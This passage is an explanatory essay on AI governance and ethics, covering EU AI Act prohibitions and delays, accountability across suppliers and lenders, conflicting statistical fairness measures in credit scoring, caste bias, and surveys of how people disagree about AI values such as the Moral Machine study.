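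Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, points out that the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the AI Act's prohibitions don't cover the new ban on AI nudification tools. Some countries also aren't ready to enforce it. According to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), 81 members of the European Parliament complained in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework. Belgium's government expects the postal and telecoms regulator to handle most of the enforcement, but its parliament hasn't yet approved the law or set a date for the vote.

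### Two older bans

The AI Act's prohibitions on social scoring and emotion recognition have applied since February 2025, and the lawmakers specified them in quite different ways.

Social scoring means rating people over time on their behaviour or personal characteristics. The EU bans it where the score leads to worse treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or that occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. These tests are standards in Kaplow's sense. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) count paying debts as social behaviour and treat a credit score as a possible "evaluation" of a person. Whether the loan applicant's score is illegal therefore depends mostly on the words "unrelated", "unjustified" and "disproportionate".

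In FPF's account of the guidelines, ordinary credit scoring is lawful if the lender uses relevant financial data and treats people proportionately, but a welfare agency may not estimate the risk of fraud from the nationality of a claimant's spouse. Many cases fall between these two. If people who charge their phones every night repay their loans more often, a lender will call phone charging related to credit because it predicts repayment. The applicant will call it unrelated because she never expected a lender to judge her by it. They disagree about what a lender is entitled to consider, not about the statistics. FPF knew of no enforcement action under this ban when it wrote, so no regulator had yet publicly resolved such a dispute.

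The ban on emotion recognition is closer to a rule. It forbids AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes that the ban was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal. Lawmakers doubted that the technology works, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures, and they worried about the power that employers and schools have over people.

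The Commission's guidelines define the ban's limits fairly exactly. Software may count how often a newsreader smiles but may not conclude that she is happy. A call centre may track anger in its customers' voices but not in its employees'. The ban also prevents an employer from inferring a worker's mood from her typing rhythm, though not from what she types.

Such distinctions are easy to follow but rather hard to defend individually. A worker whose employer infers her mood from her emails has much the same complaint as one whose employer infers it from her keystrokes. The Commission took the distinction from the Act's definition of emotion recognition, which covers only the use of biometric data (measurements of the body or its movements). The separate clause that bans emotion recognition at work and in education does not mention biometric data. The Commission's reading is plausible, but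 it narrows workers' protection. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Until it does, most companies will probably follow the Commission's examples.

### Why the high-risk duties are late

The AI Act allows credit scoring but classes it as "high-risk", along with AI used in hiring, education and policing. Providers of such systems must manage risks, use suitable data and make human oversight possible. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but in the July regulation the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices and toys, it moved the start date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

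The lawmakers said they delayed the duties mainly because the harmonised standards meant to spell them out were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce them. Of the six elements, the Act named the duty-holders and the penalties but left much of the conduct and the threshold to standards bodies, which had not finished their work. The law firm Cooley describes the delay as a way to spare companies from having to prove compliance "without finalized benchmarks".

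That is a fair reason for some delay, because a company that has to guess what "appropriate" oversight means may spend heavily on the wrong thing. But following a harmonised standard is only one way to comply, and a bank doesn't need one to know that it should check its scoring data for mistakes. The delay hurts people like the loan applicant, and it could last beyond 2027. A system already on the market by the new deadline is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. If the system is meant for use by public authorities, however, the provider and the authority have until August 2030 to comply. In the meantime, the applicant can still use her rights under data protection law.

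### What medicine has and AI lacks

Some critics doubted from the start that principles would change how developers behave. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that AI ethics principles resemble those of medical ethics, but that AI development lacks four things that make principles work in medicine: a common aim with a duty to put the patient first, a long professional history, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability.

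The lack of a common aim has changed least. Doctors and patients both want the patient to be healthy, and a doctor who puts someone else's interests first breaches a duty to the patient. A developer at a credit-scoring firm works for the firm, whose customers are banks. The AI Act gives the firm duties that protect credit applicants, but it doesn't make the firm act on their behalf.

AI developers still have no equivalent of medicine's long tradition of oaths and codes, but they do have some codes. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested the best-known one, written by a professional society called the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short stories about ethical choices at work and asked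 what they would do. They told some participants to consider the code and found no effect on their answers compared with those of a control group.

The experiment tested the effect of a brief look at a code, not years of training in it. The choices were imaginary, and nobody risked a job by ignoring the code or following it. With 168 participants, the researchers could also have missed a small effect. The result still casts doubt on whether a company can improve decisions by publishing principles and emailing them to its staff, but it is weak evidence about codes that managers enforce.

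Methods have improved since Mittelstadt wrote. Developers can now train a model to refuse requests and can filter its output, and EU regulators have published examples of what the law forbids. Under the AI Act, some deployers will have to assess how a high-risk system might affect people's fundamental rights, and the AI Office must write a questionnaire for this assessment. It is too early to call these methods proven because the standards are unfinished.

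Legal accountability has changed most, at least in Europe, where a company can now be fined 7 percent of its turnover. Professional accountability has hardly changed. Unlike doctors, developers have no licence that can be taken away, although Mittelstadt recommended licensing the developers of high-risk AI.

Mittelstadt's comparison is somewhat generous to medicine. From 1932 to 1972, American government doctors left hundreds of Black men in Alabama with untreated syphilis in order to study the disease. These doctors had oaths, licences and a professional tradition. The United States passed a law to protect research subjects in 1974, after a newspaper story exposed the study. The case supports Mittelstadt's conclusion that principles are not enough, but it also suggests his four conditions aren't enough without outsiders who can find out what is happening.

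### The case for vague principles

Vague rules have advantages. Lawmakers who don't understand a new product may do better to forbid "unreasonable" risks and learn from cases than to guess at a numerical limit. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, similarly told Euronews that legislation is "much slower than innovation", so regulation needs to be principled and based on risk. A precise rule also shows companies how to avoid it. An employer forbidden to analyse typing rhythms can buy software that analyses emails instead, whereas a ban on "intrusive monitoring" might have covered both.

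Vague words also let people act together before they agree on a definition. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such arrangements "incompletely theorized agreements" in a 1995 article of that name. Governments that sign a declaration on dignity without defining the word can start cooperating on the cases where their views coincide, but they might never sign anything if they had to define it first. A vague standard can also lead a company to examine its own conduct. A bank that must treat applicants "fairly" has to consider whether it does, but if it is given a checklist instead, it may consider only the items listed.

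These arguments are good, but they apply mainly to the conduct and the threshold. It is hard to justify being vague about who has the duty, who enforces it or what happens after a breach. Vagueness about conduct works only if someone eventually decides cases and publishes the reasons, so that the next company has less to guess. Otherwise the company interprets its own duty, and the person it has harmed must pay a lawyer to argue for another interpretation. A Belgian woman who finds a fake nude of herself can live with some uncertainty about the word "reasonable", but she needs to know which office will take her complaint.

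## Defining accountability and fair treatment

An office that takes complaints is only one part of accountability. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If the loan applicant complains to the data protection authority about being refused, the bank is the actor and the authority is the forum. Courts, parliaments, professional bodies and journalists can also be forums.

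Bovens wrote of consequences rather than sanctions because many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but still get people redress. Bad publicity counts as a consequence, and so does a forum's decision to block what the actor wants to do. Consequences don't have to follow every time, but if they aren't possible, the actor is only supplying information.

People often call an organisation accountable when they mean that it behaves well. Bovens considered this broad sense "essentially contested", Gallie's term, because standards of good behaviour vary with the role, the place and the speaker. His own narrower sense is easier to check because it depends on whether somebody can question the organisation and whether it can face consequences. By this test, a bank's ethics board can hold the bank's data scientists to account, but it is less able to hold the bank itself to account, because the bank appoints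 the board's members and can ignore them.

Bovens also noted that French, German, Spanish, Japanese and some other languages had no exact equivalent of "accountability" and did not separate it from "responsibility". A declaration's promise of accountability may therefore be looser in translation than in English.

A person can be responsible for a harm without being accountable to anyone. An engineer may know that her mistake led a bank to refuse someone a loan, and feel bad about it, while nobody asks her to explain. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. A bank can meet that duty by settling a claim without explaining or admitting anything. It can also be accountable without being liable, if it has to justify a refusal to a regulator who then finds the refusal lawful. Transparency helps those who hold a bank to account, but it cannot replace them. A bank that publishes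 its software's error rates is transparent even if nobody reads them and it answers no questions.

### A wrong refusal with three contributors

Suppose the loan applicant once took two years off work to care for her father. A supplier's model misclassifies the gap as unemployment and gives her a score of 580 instead of the correct 640. The bank used to lend to anyone above 560 but raised its cut-off to 600 last spring. A clerk spends a minute on the file and accepts the recommendation to refuse the loan. She would have got the loan if the model had classified the gap correctly, if the bank had kept its old cut-off, or if the clerk had read her letter about her father.

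When she complains, the supplier, the bank and the clerk may all answer truthfully. The supplier can say that it only sells scores and that the bank chose the cut-off. The bank can say that it bought a tested model and had a human check the result. The clerk cannot see how the model works, has forty files to review before lunch, and needs a manager's signature to overrule it.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands". *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) explains that the most obvious cause of a harm is often not the source of the decision behind it. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) lists Nissenbaum's three other barriers to responsibility, and the loan case has all of them. The supplier may dismiss the misread gap as a bug, as if nobody were responsible for bugs. The clerk blames the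 computer. The supplier owns and profits from the model, but its contract with the bank excludes liability for mistakes. *No One to Blame* (2026) includes shifting blame to end users among its conditions of AI unaccountability. The bank, for example, might tell the applicant that she should have explained the gap on the form.

Buying software in parts makes it harder to assign accountability. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes interviews in which engineers took responsibility only for the components they directly controlled. Poor records make it hard to trace a failure, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment. Sometimes a system fails even though no single component is defective. For example, a cautious model and a cautious cut-off may each be sensible, but together they could refuse too many people.

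*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. This seems fair to the clerk, who had little knowledge and even less control. The supplier would have to correct how its model handles career breaks, and the bank would have to test its cut-off and give its staff time to read. But the applicant cannot work out each party's share of responsibility herself, because the supplier and the bank hold the evidence.

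It would be simpler for a rejected loan applicant if the bank had to answer for the whole decision and could then pursue the scoring firm. But a small lender may be unable to make a large scoring firm explain anything, while a regulator with power over both could. In the EU, the SCHUFA ruling may already give the applicant a claim against the scoring firm, even if a bank clerk approved the refusal.

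### Fairness measures that conflict

Even a forum with power over everyone involved needs a standard to judge by. In 2016, ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Both claims were true, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the two standards of fairness had to conflict because the groups had different recorded rates of reoffending. In data from Broward County, Florida, the rates were 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

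Her result applies to any yes-or-no prediction, including a lender's prediction that somebody will default. It relates four quantities within a group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who would default.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people predicted to default who really would.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of defaulters whom the software misses.
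- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of reliable borrowers whom the software wrongly predicts will default.

The formula follows from counting people. In a group of N applicants, pN would default, and the software correctly flags p(1 − FNR)N of them. For each person it correctly flags, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV reliable borrowers. Multiplying these two numbers gives the number of reliable borrowers it flags, and dividing that by the total number of reliable borrowers, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate.

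Suppose a bank refuses every applicant whom its software flags as likely to default. There are two groups of 100 applicants, and half of group A would default but only a fifth of group B. In both groups, 80% of the applicants flagged would default (a PPV of 0.8), and the software misses 20% of those who would default (an FNR of 0.2).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
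| Defaulters refused | 40 | 16 |
| Defaulters given a loan | 10 | 4 |
| Would repay | 50 | 80 |
| Reliable borrowers refused | 10 | 4 |
| Refusals that are correct (PPV) | 40 of 50, or 80% | 16 of 20, or 80% |
| Reliable borrowers refused (FPR) | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 80, or 5% |

The bank can truthfully say that a refusal is equally well founded in both groups, even though a reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be turned away as one in group B.

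The bank could cut group A's false positive rate to 5 percent while keeping 80 percent of its refusals correct. The formula implies that the false negative rate for that group would then rise to 80 percent, so the bank would lend to 40 of the 50 defaulters. It could instead raise group B's false positive rate to 20 percent by refusing 12 more reliable borrowers, but half the refusals in group B would then be mistakes, and nobody in group A would be better off. Chouldechova thought it might be best, at least in some cases, to let the PPV differ between groups, which a lender could do by giving each group its own cut-off. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the software never flags a reliable borrower, and lenders can't count on either condition.

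### Choosing between the measures

Equal PPV, which statisticians call predictive parity, appeals to people who think a bank should treat applicants according to the evidence about them. They consider it unfair for the bank to refuse someone in group B on weaker evidence than it would need to refuse someone in group A. Utilitarians often have reason to want a score to mean the same thing for everyone too, because the bank can then make the loans that are likely to do the most good. But they would give up predictive parity if another rule produced better results overall.

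Equal error rates appeal more to people who start from respect for each person. A reliable borrower in group A has done nothing to deserve a higher risk of wrongful refusal, and it doesn't help her that the bank's refusals are accurate on average. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argued in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that predictive parity concerns what to believe about people, while error rates are more relevant to how to treat them. Her argument is strong in lending, where the refusal causes the harm, not the bank's opinion of the borrower.

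People who think the groups are entitled to equal shares of credit will prefer statistical parity, under which the bank refuses the same proportion of each group. In the example, it refuses 50 people in group A and 20 in group B. Chouldechova considered statistical parity suitable for jobs or university places but hard to justify for predicting crime. Lending falls between these cases, since a loan is an opportunity but can ruin a borrower who can't afford it.

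Brian Hedden, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), doubted that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves. He imagined people who each hold a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and who are randomly assigned to one of two rooms. Software that predicts each flip from its label alone treats everyone fairly, but its error rates can differ between the rooms because the mix of coins differs. This seems right about coins, but borrowers are different because the way other people have treated them can affect their chance of repaying.

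### When the base rates are unjust

Some critics think the impossibility result matters less than it first appears, because the formula takes each group's base rate as given. That rate may be wrong, or it may be accurate but the result of an injustice.

Chouldechova herself noted that her figures could be wrong because they counted only the reoffenders whom the police had caught. American police were solving only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. If they caught offenders in one group more often, the recorded base rates would exaggerate the difference between the groups. Banks also have incomplete data because they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.

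An accurate base rate can reflect injustice too. If lenders have long charged group A higher interest, its members will default more often partly because their repayments are larger. They may also have less wealth to fall back on. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a National Consumer Law Center press release (Rouzer, 2026), reports that the gap in homeownership between Black and white Americans was 30 percentage points in 2022, wider than in 1960. If fairer loans and wages brought group A's base rate down to 20 percent, the same software would have a false positive rate of 5 percent in both groups, and the conflict would disappear.

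The objection is persuasive as advice to governments, which can change wages, schools and the price of credit. It helps a bank much less, because the bank has to decide on today's applications and can't undo an injustice by lending people money they can't repay. The objection also doesn't apply to every difference in base rates. Young applicants, for example, may default more often simply because they have had less time to save.

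### What EU and American law require

EU discrimination law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination (Meding, 2025, *It's complicated*) rather than picking one of these measures. A bank discriminates directly if it treats a woman worse than a man in a comparable situation because of her sex, even if it doesn't intend to. It discriminates indirectly if it uses an apparently neutral criterion, such as an unbroken career, that disadvantages women. The bank can defend indirect discrimination by showing a legitimate aim and appropriate means. Judges therefore decide case by case how far a bank's wish to avoid losses can justify such a criterion.

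The AI Act is more technical but no more definite about fairness. Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps against them. The Act doesn't define "bias" or set a fairness measure, and it regulates biased outputs directly only where a system keeps learning and its outputs may influence its future inputs. The data behind the software in the example may describe both groups accurately, so the software could pass a data check and still turn away reliable borrowers in group A four times as often as those in the other group. Ordinary discrimination law would still apply to those refusals. Meding also warns of "fairness hacking", in which a company reports whichever measure makes its system look fair. Fairness hacking will remain easy until a court, a regulator or a standards committee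 chooses a measure.

The United States has moved away from judging lenders by the effects of their decisions. For almost fifty years, federal credit rules allowed "disparate impact" claims, which challenge a neutral policy that falls more heavily on a protected group and has no legitimate business justification. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ended these claims in its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Lenders still may not treat people differently because of race or sex, or deliberately use a stand-in for either.

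The CFPB argued that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics and has no wording about effects. Congressional reports from the 1970s supported an effects test, but the agency gave the text more weight. It also feared that lenders would start considering race or sex to avoid liability. This worry is reasonable for separate cut-offs for each group, which make a person's treatment depend on her group. But a lender can often reduce a disparate impact just by dropping a criterion that predicts very little.

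Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal came from individuals, and many commenters opposed it. Several groups argued that effects matter more now that lenders use AI. A model can find a proxy for sex among thousands of variables without anyone intending it to, so an applicant may be able to show a pattern of refusals but not prove that anyone meant to discriminate.

The change is not final, and two lawsuits seek to overturn it. The NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* describes one in the District of Columbia, and Rouzer reports another, which two community groups filed in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. The Supreme Court allows disparate-impact claims in employment and housing but has never decided whether the credit law allows them. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reports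 in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. California's legislature, by contrast, has passed a bill to let the state step up its own enforcement, according to Place (2026) in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*.

### Caste as a missing category

A fairness measure detects unfairness only between the groups that someone chose to compare. In India, one of the most important divisions is caste, a ranked social identity inherited at birth. In 2021, Sambasivan and colleagues at Google Research found that researchers working on algorithmic fairness mostly studied race and gender, using categories drawn from American law and public debate. Dalits, whom the caste system places at the bottom, and Adivasis, India's indigenous peoples, together make up about a quarter of the population, but fairness researchers had largely ignored them.

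The team interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who worked with marginalised communities, and studied Indian AI systems and policies. The study shows how software could discriminate by caste without recording it, because a person's surname, occupation, language or neighbourhood may reveal it. Postcodes, which American researchers often use as a proxy for race, are less reliable in India because slums and expensive houses can stand side by side. The study cannot show how often lenders discriminate by caste, because the interviewees were experts, not a sample of borrowers.

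Indian credit data can also attribute behavior to the wrong person. Some lending apps judged applicants by whether they phoned their parents daily or had more than 58 contacts, criteria that are harder to meet for someone who shares a phone. One interviewee had found that women took out and repaid loans in the names of male relatives because they expected the scoring to be biased against women. The lender's records would credit those repayments to men, so its base rate for women would be wrong, as would any comparison of error rates that relied on it.

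Nearly all the interviewees discussed India's approach to fairness, the "reservations" that set aside places for disadvantaged groups. India's constitution provides for them as a remedy for centuries of subordination, and the quotas range from 30 to 80 percent depending on the policy. They are closer to statistical parity than to equal error rates, since they guarantee a share of places regardless of any prediction. American law restricts this approach far more. The CFPB's new rule also restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and the NCLC thinks it practically ends them for profit-making lenders. If a bank set aside loans for a historically excluded group, the policy could therefore be a remedy for injustice by Indian standards but unjust by American ones.

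Researchers have since begun to test AI for caste bias. *Casteist but Not Racist?* (Khandelwal et al., 2023) found that most of the language models tested readily produced stereotypes about caste and religion in India, more so than the racial and gender stereotypes that Western researchers usually study. The study examined text generated by the models, not credit decisions.

Legal protection against caste discrimination in lending is uncertain outside India. American credit law covers race, colour, religion and national origin but does not mention caste. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights does not mention it either, but a court could well read the Charter's terms "social origin" and "birth" as including caste. Even then, a Dalit applicant in Europe would have to prove that her surname lowered her score. To check, the bank would need to know its applicants' castes, which many Dalits have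 good reason not to disclose.

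## How far people disagree, and about what

Two Dalit applicants might disagree about whether their bank should record caste to check its scores for bias. If one expects the records to leak and the other doesn't, a security audit might bring them closer together. But they could also agree about the risk, care about both privacy and equal treatment, and still disagree because one of them cares more about privacy, and an audit wouldn't help with that. Anyone writing a rule on recording caste needs to know what people disagree about, as well as how many are on each side.

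### Four kinds of disagreement

People who argue about ethical treatment can disagree about words, about facts, about how much weight to give the values they share, or about which basic values to hold.

| Disagreement over | Example from lending | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Words | One person calls a bank fair if its scores are accurate, another if everyone is able to apply | Better drafting, such as a separate term for each meaning |
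| Facts | Whether people who left work to care for a parent default more often | Evidence, such as repayment records |
| The weight of shared values | How much accuracy a bank should give up to protect applicants' privacy | Neither, though people can often compromise |
| Basic values | Whether a woman's family is entitled to any say in her borrowing | Neither, and compromise is harder |

In "Verbal Disputes" (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed testing whether a disagreement is over a word by having both sides stop using it and seeing whether they still disagree. If ProPublica and Northpointe had given up the word "fair", they could have accepted each other's figures on COMPAS. They would probably still have disagreed about whether courts should use the software, which a better definition of "fair" would not have settled.

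Evidence can also leave the main question open, as in the dispute over whether a lender may consider how often people charge their phones.

It is harder to tell a disagreement over how much weight a value deserves from one over basic values, because someone who gives a value almost no weight behaves much like someone who rejects it. The difference shows when people try to compromise. If a bank and a privacy campaigner both want accurate scores and private records, each can accept a little less of one in exchange for more of the other. But a woman who thinks her husband has no right to a say in her loan gains nothing from a compromise in which the bank only informs him.

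### Agreement on a word

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed survey answers in which 1,500 people instructed an AI model how to behave. The respondents were English-speaking online workers from 75 countries, and their answers averaged 40 words. One researcher read all the answers and recorded which values each person asked for or rejected, using a list adapted from psychology. Truthfulness was the most popular value, at 49 percent, and no other value reached 25 percent.

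Most people who wanted truthfulness only used words like "factual" or "accurate", but some explained what they meant. Some wanted the AI to collect information from all sides and let them decide. Others wanted expert consensus or peer-reviewed claims. A few wanted facts that are unpopular or politically incorrect. When most experts agree on a question but a few don't, one model cannot please all of these people, because some want it to report the consensus and others want it to give every worldview equal weight.

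A drafter could improve on "truthful" by replacing it with separate duties to cite sources, admit uncertainty and report minority views. Many people who want one of these duties would accept the others. But the drafter would then have to specify when a minority view deserves space, and the respondents would no longer agree.

The 49 percent figure is rough. Respondents wrote whatever came to mind, so the other 51 percent may have taken truthfulness for granted. A second researcher independently coded a tenth of the answers using the same list of definitions, and the two researchers often disagreed about what a respondent had asked for. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

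People also disagree about what the words in AI principles mean. Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, asked 14 experts from 10 countries, including Kenya, Bangladesh, Jamaica and New Zealand, to define privacy, transparency, fairness and two other common values. Many described privacy as something that families or communities hold jointly. Transparency meant being able to question and trust a system, more than reading a technical description of it. One expert described farmers who became uncomfortable about sharing their data because nobody could explain how an AI tool predicted rain. Fairness meant that people could get access to AI and help design it, whereas developers often define it by comparing outcomes between groups.

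Oguine and colleagues call the difference between a principle's official and local meanings a "translation gap". Better drafting could close some of these gaps. For example, a rule can require a bank to provide both equal error rates and access for people without smartphones. Privacy is more difficult because people can disagree about more than what the word means. A law could protect a family's information as well as a person's, but if an applicant wants to give a lender her family's medical history and her brother objects, somebody has to decide whose consent counts.

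The interviews are good evidence that these meanings exist, but not of how common they are. The researchers approached 62 people and interviewed 14, with only one from most of the countries. They may also have encouraged differences by asking the experts to define each value "based on your cultural context". An expert who gave the OECD's exact definition of privacy would have seemed not to answer the question. Oguine and colleagues also attribute a remark about Māori families, who "talk about us, rather than I", to an academic listed under Bangladesh. Either the label is wrong or an outsider was describing Māori culture.

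### Facts that evidence may not settle

Evidence settles a disagreement over facts only if somebody can collect it and both sides accept it. A bank could lend to a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject and see how many repay, but some would fall into debt they couldn't afford. Whether better data justifies that harm is itself an ethical question.

Even when evidence exists, people may not trust its source. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 conversations between survey participants and AI models. Twelve contained factual claims by the model, and nine of those had at least one mistake. In two cases, the user preferred the answer with the most mistakes. Another user asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and thought the model's accurate replies were propaganda. Fifty conversations are too few to show how often this happens, but the vaccine case illustrates why publishing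 more evidence may not be enough. To convince that user, a regulator would first have to address which sources to trust.

### How people weigh lives

In 2016, researchers at MIT and other universities launched the Moral Machine, a website that is the best-known attempt to measure how people weigh values an AI system might have to trade off. It showed visitors a driverless car whose brakes had failed and asked them who should die. In one example, the car could either kill three elderly pedestrians who were crossing against the signal or swerve and kill its three passengers, including a boy.

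*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The website varied nine features, such as the age, sex and number of the possible victims, in millions of combinations, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each feature averaged over all the others. Respondents were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. The other two strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets and more people over fewer.

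The researchers then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each by how similar their preferences were, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. People in the Southern cluster also strongly favoured women and cared less than others about saving humans before pets.

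These differences are mostly in how much weight people give each preference. The researchers grouped countries by how far each was above or below the average, so a country's low score for sparing the young doesn't mean people there preferred to save the old. Likewise, people in nearly all countries favoured women to some extent. The same clusters appeared among visitors who looked only at the pictures, so differences in language probably don't explain them.

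The differences between countries also correlated moderately with social and economic conditions, though the correlations don't show what caused the preferences. People in more individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving the larger group. People in countries with more unequal incomes were more inclined to save an executive before a homeless person. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

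Respondents found the website themselves, often because it had gone viral, so they were not a representative sample of any country. Awad and colleagues thought they probably resembled internet-connected people interested in driverless cars. The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. The scenarios were also artificial, because they assumed certainty about who everyone was and exactly who would die.

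### When people can choose equality

A more serious objection is that the Moral Machine gave respondents no option to treat people equally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, put similar questions to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. When respondents had to choose between men and women, 87.7 percent saved the women. When a second group could also choose equal treatment, 97.9 percent chose it. About 80 percent wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally.

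Awad's team replied that the wording had made equality too attractive. Two of the options mentioned killing, while the third was to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally". That option could just as accurately have been worded as killing them indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had tried a version that did mention killing in another survey. Support for equality fell by between 16 and 27 percentage points on half the questions, but 92.6 percent still wanted the car to ignore gender.

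The Moral Machine team also had unpublished answers from 585,531 visitors who had used sliders to state their preferences directly. For gender, fitness and social status, the most common position was the middle, which meant equal treatment, although the same people's earlier choices had favoured saving people of high status. Most visitors still wanted to save the young. The slider answers may overstate this preference, because each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, and some people may have left it near there.

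The two sides agree on more than their exchange suggests. People mostly don't want cars to consider sex or social status, even if they favor one group when they have to pick a victim, so it would be a mistake to base a rule on the website's results for those features. Age remains unsettled, because most people choose to treat ages equally in one question format and to save the young in the other. Awad and colleagues allowed that many people may not have a settled preference. Some of the apparent disagreement between countries could come from asking people to choose between options they would all prefer to avoid, but Bigman and Gray didn't test this outside two Western countries.

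Expert opinion differed from the public's more sharply than some countries differed from each other. In 2017, a German government commission proposed that driverless cars not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. In Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, the transport researcher Noah Goodall called some of the public's choices unethical, such as saving dogs before criminals. Individuals weren't always consistent either. In an earlier survey of nearly 2,000 people, respondents thought a car should value passengers and pedestrians equally, but they would rather buy one that put its passengers first. A regulator who asked these people how cars should behave would therefore reach a different conclusion than a car company that looked at its sales.

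### What users want from ordinary products

Most AI systems never have to choose whom to kill. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to imagine one situation, either medical treatment, a bank loan or a course taught by AI, and to choose between two AI systems eleven times. Each system came with four of the eleven principles that Jobin and colleagues had found in their review, each explained in a few short phrases. Justice and fairness, for example, included being able to appeal against the AI's decisions.

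Privacy was the most popular principle overall, followed by fairness and transparency. Fairness came first for loans. Sustainability and solidarity came last, but the preferences were weak. In the statistical model, each principle has a score, and the probability that someone chooses system A over system B is

P(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

where d is A's total score minus B's. Privacy scored 0.226 and solidarity 0. If two systems are identical except that one offers privacy where the other offers solidarity, the model predicts that people will choose the private one about 56 percent of the time, little better than a coin toss.

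The researchers then sorted the participants into four groups by their choices. They called 47 percent "ethically disengaged" because this group had no clear preference for any principle, except a slight one for responsibility (developers accepting legal liability). Another 32 percent cared moderately about nearly everything, 13 percent cared mostly about privacy, and 8 percent cared mostly about safety.

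The label "disengaged" may be unfair to the largest group. Carroll and colleagues suggest that its members trust institutions to look after such matters. They might just as well have thought all the principles important, or been bored. Participants choosing at random would have given much the same answers, and the only attention check came before the experiment began. But random choices wouldn't explain the group's slight preference for responsibility, so at least some members were paying attention.

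Participants' country predicted which group they belonged to, but their age, gender and knowledge of AI did not. The results imply that about 64 percent of the Chinese participants were in the disengaged group, compared with 35 percent of the Australians. Privacy had nearly five times as much influence on choices in Australia as in China.

It is risky to conclude that Chinese people care less about privacy. The Chinese participants were 32.5 years old on average and the Americans 42.0, so differences between the two countries could partly reflect age. The analysis of the four groups considered age and country together, which reduces this problem, but the comparison of how much each country valued each principle did not adjust for age. All the Chinese participants also came from a different recruitment company from everyone else, so no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of living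 in China from that of belonging to the company's panel.

Some of the difference may come from the questionnaires' wording. The Chinese participants gave much less weight than the others to non-maleficence. Its heading in the German questionnaire was *Kein Schaden*, "no harm", but the Chinese heading was *wu eyi*, "without malice". Few people would pay extra for software because it lacks malice. The phrases under the heading did mention safety and unintended harm, so the translation probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

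### Disagreements over basic values

Some people want AI to have features that others reject. In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study, 65 percent of the people who mentioned guardrails (limits on what a model will discuss or do) wanted them and 23 percent rejected them. Of those who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57 percent wanted it and 33 percent didn't. Some asked for emotional support, even from a model that only pretended to care, while others found the idea creepy or worried that AI would replace human relationships.

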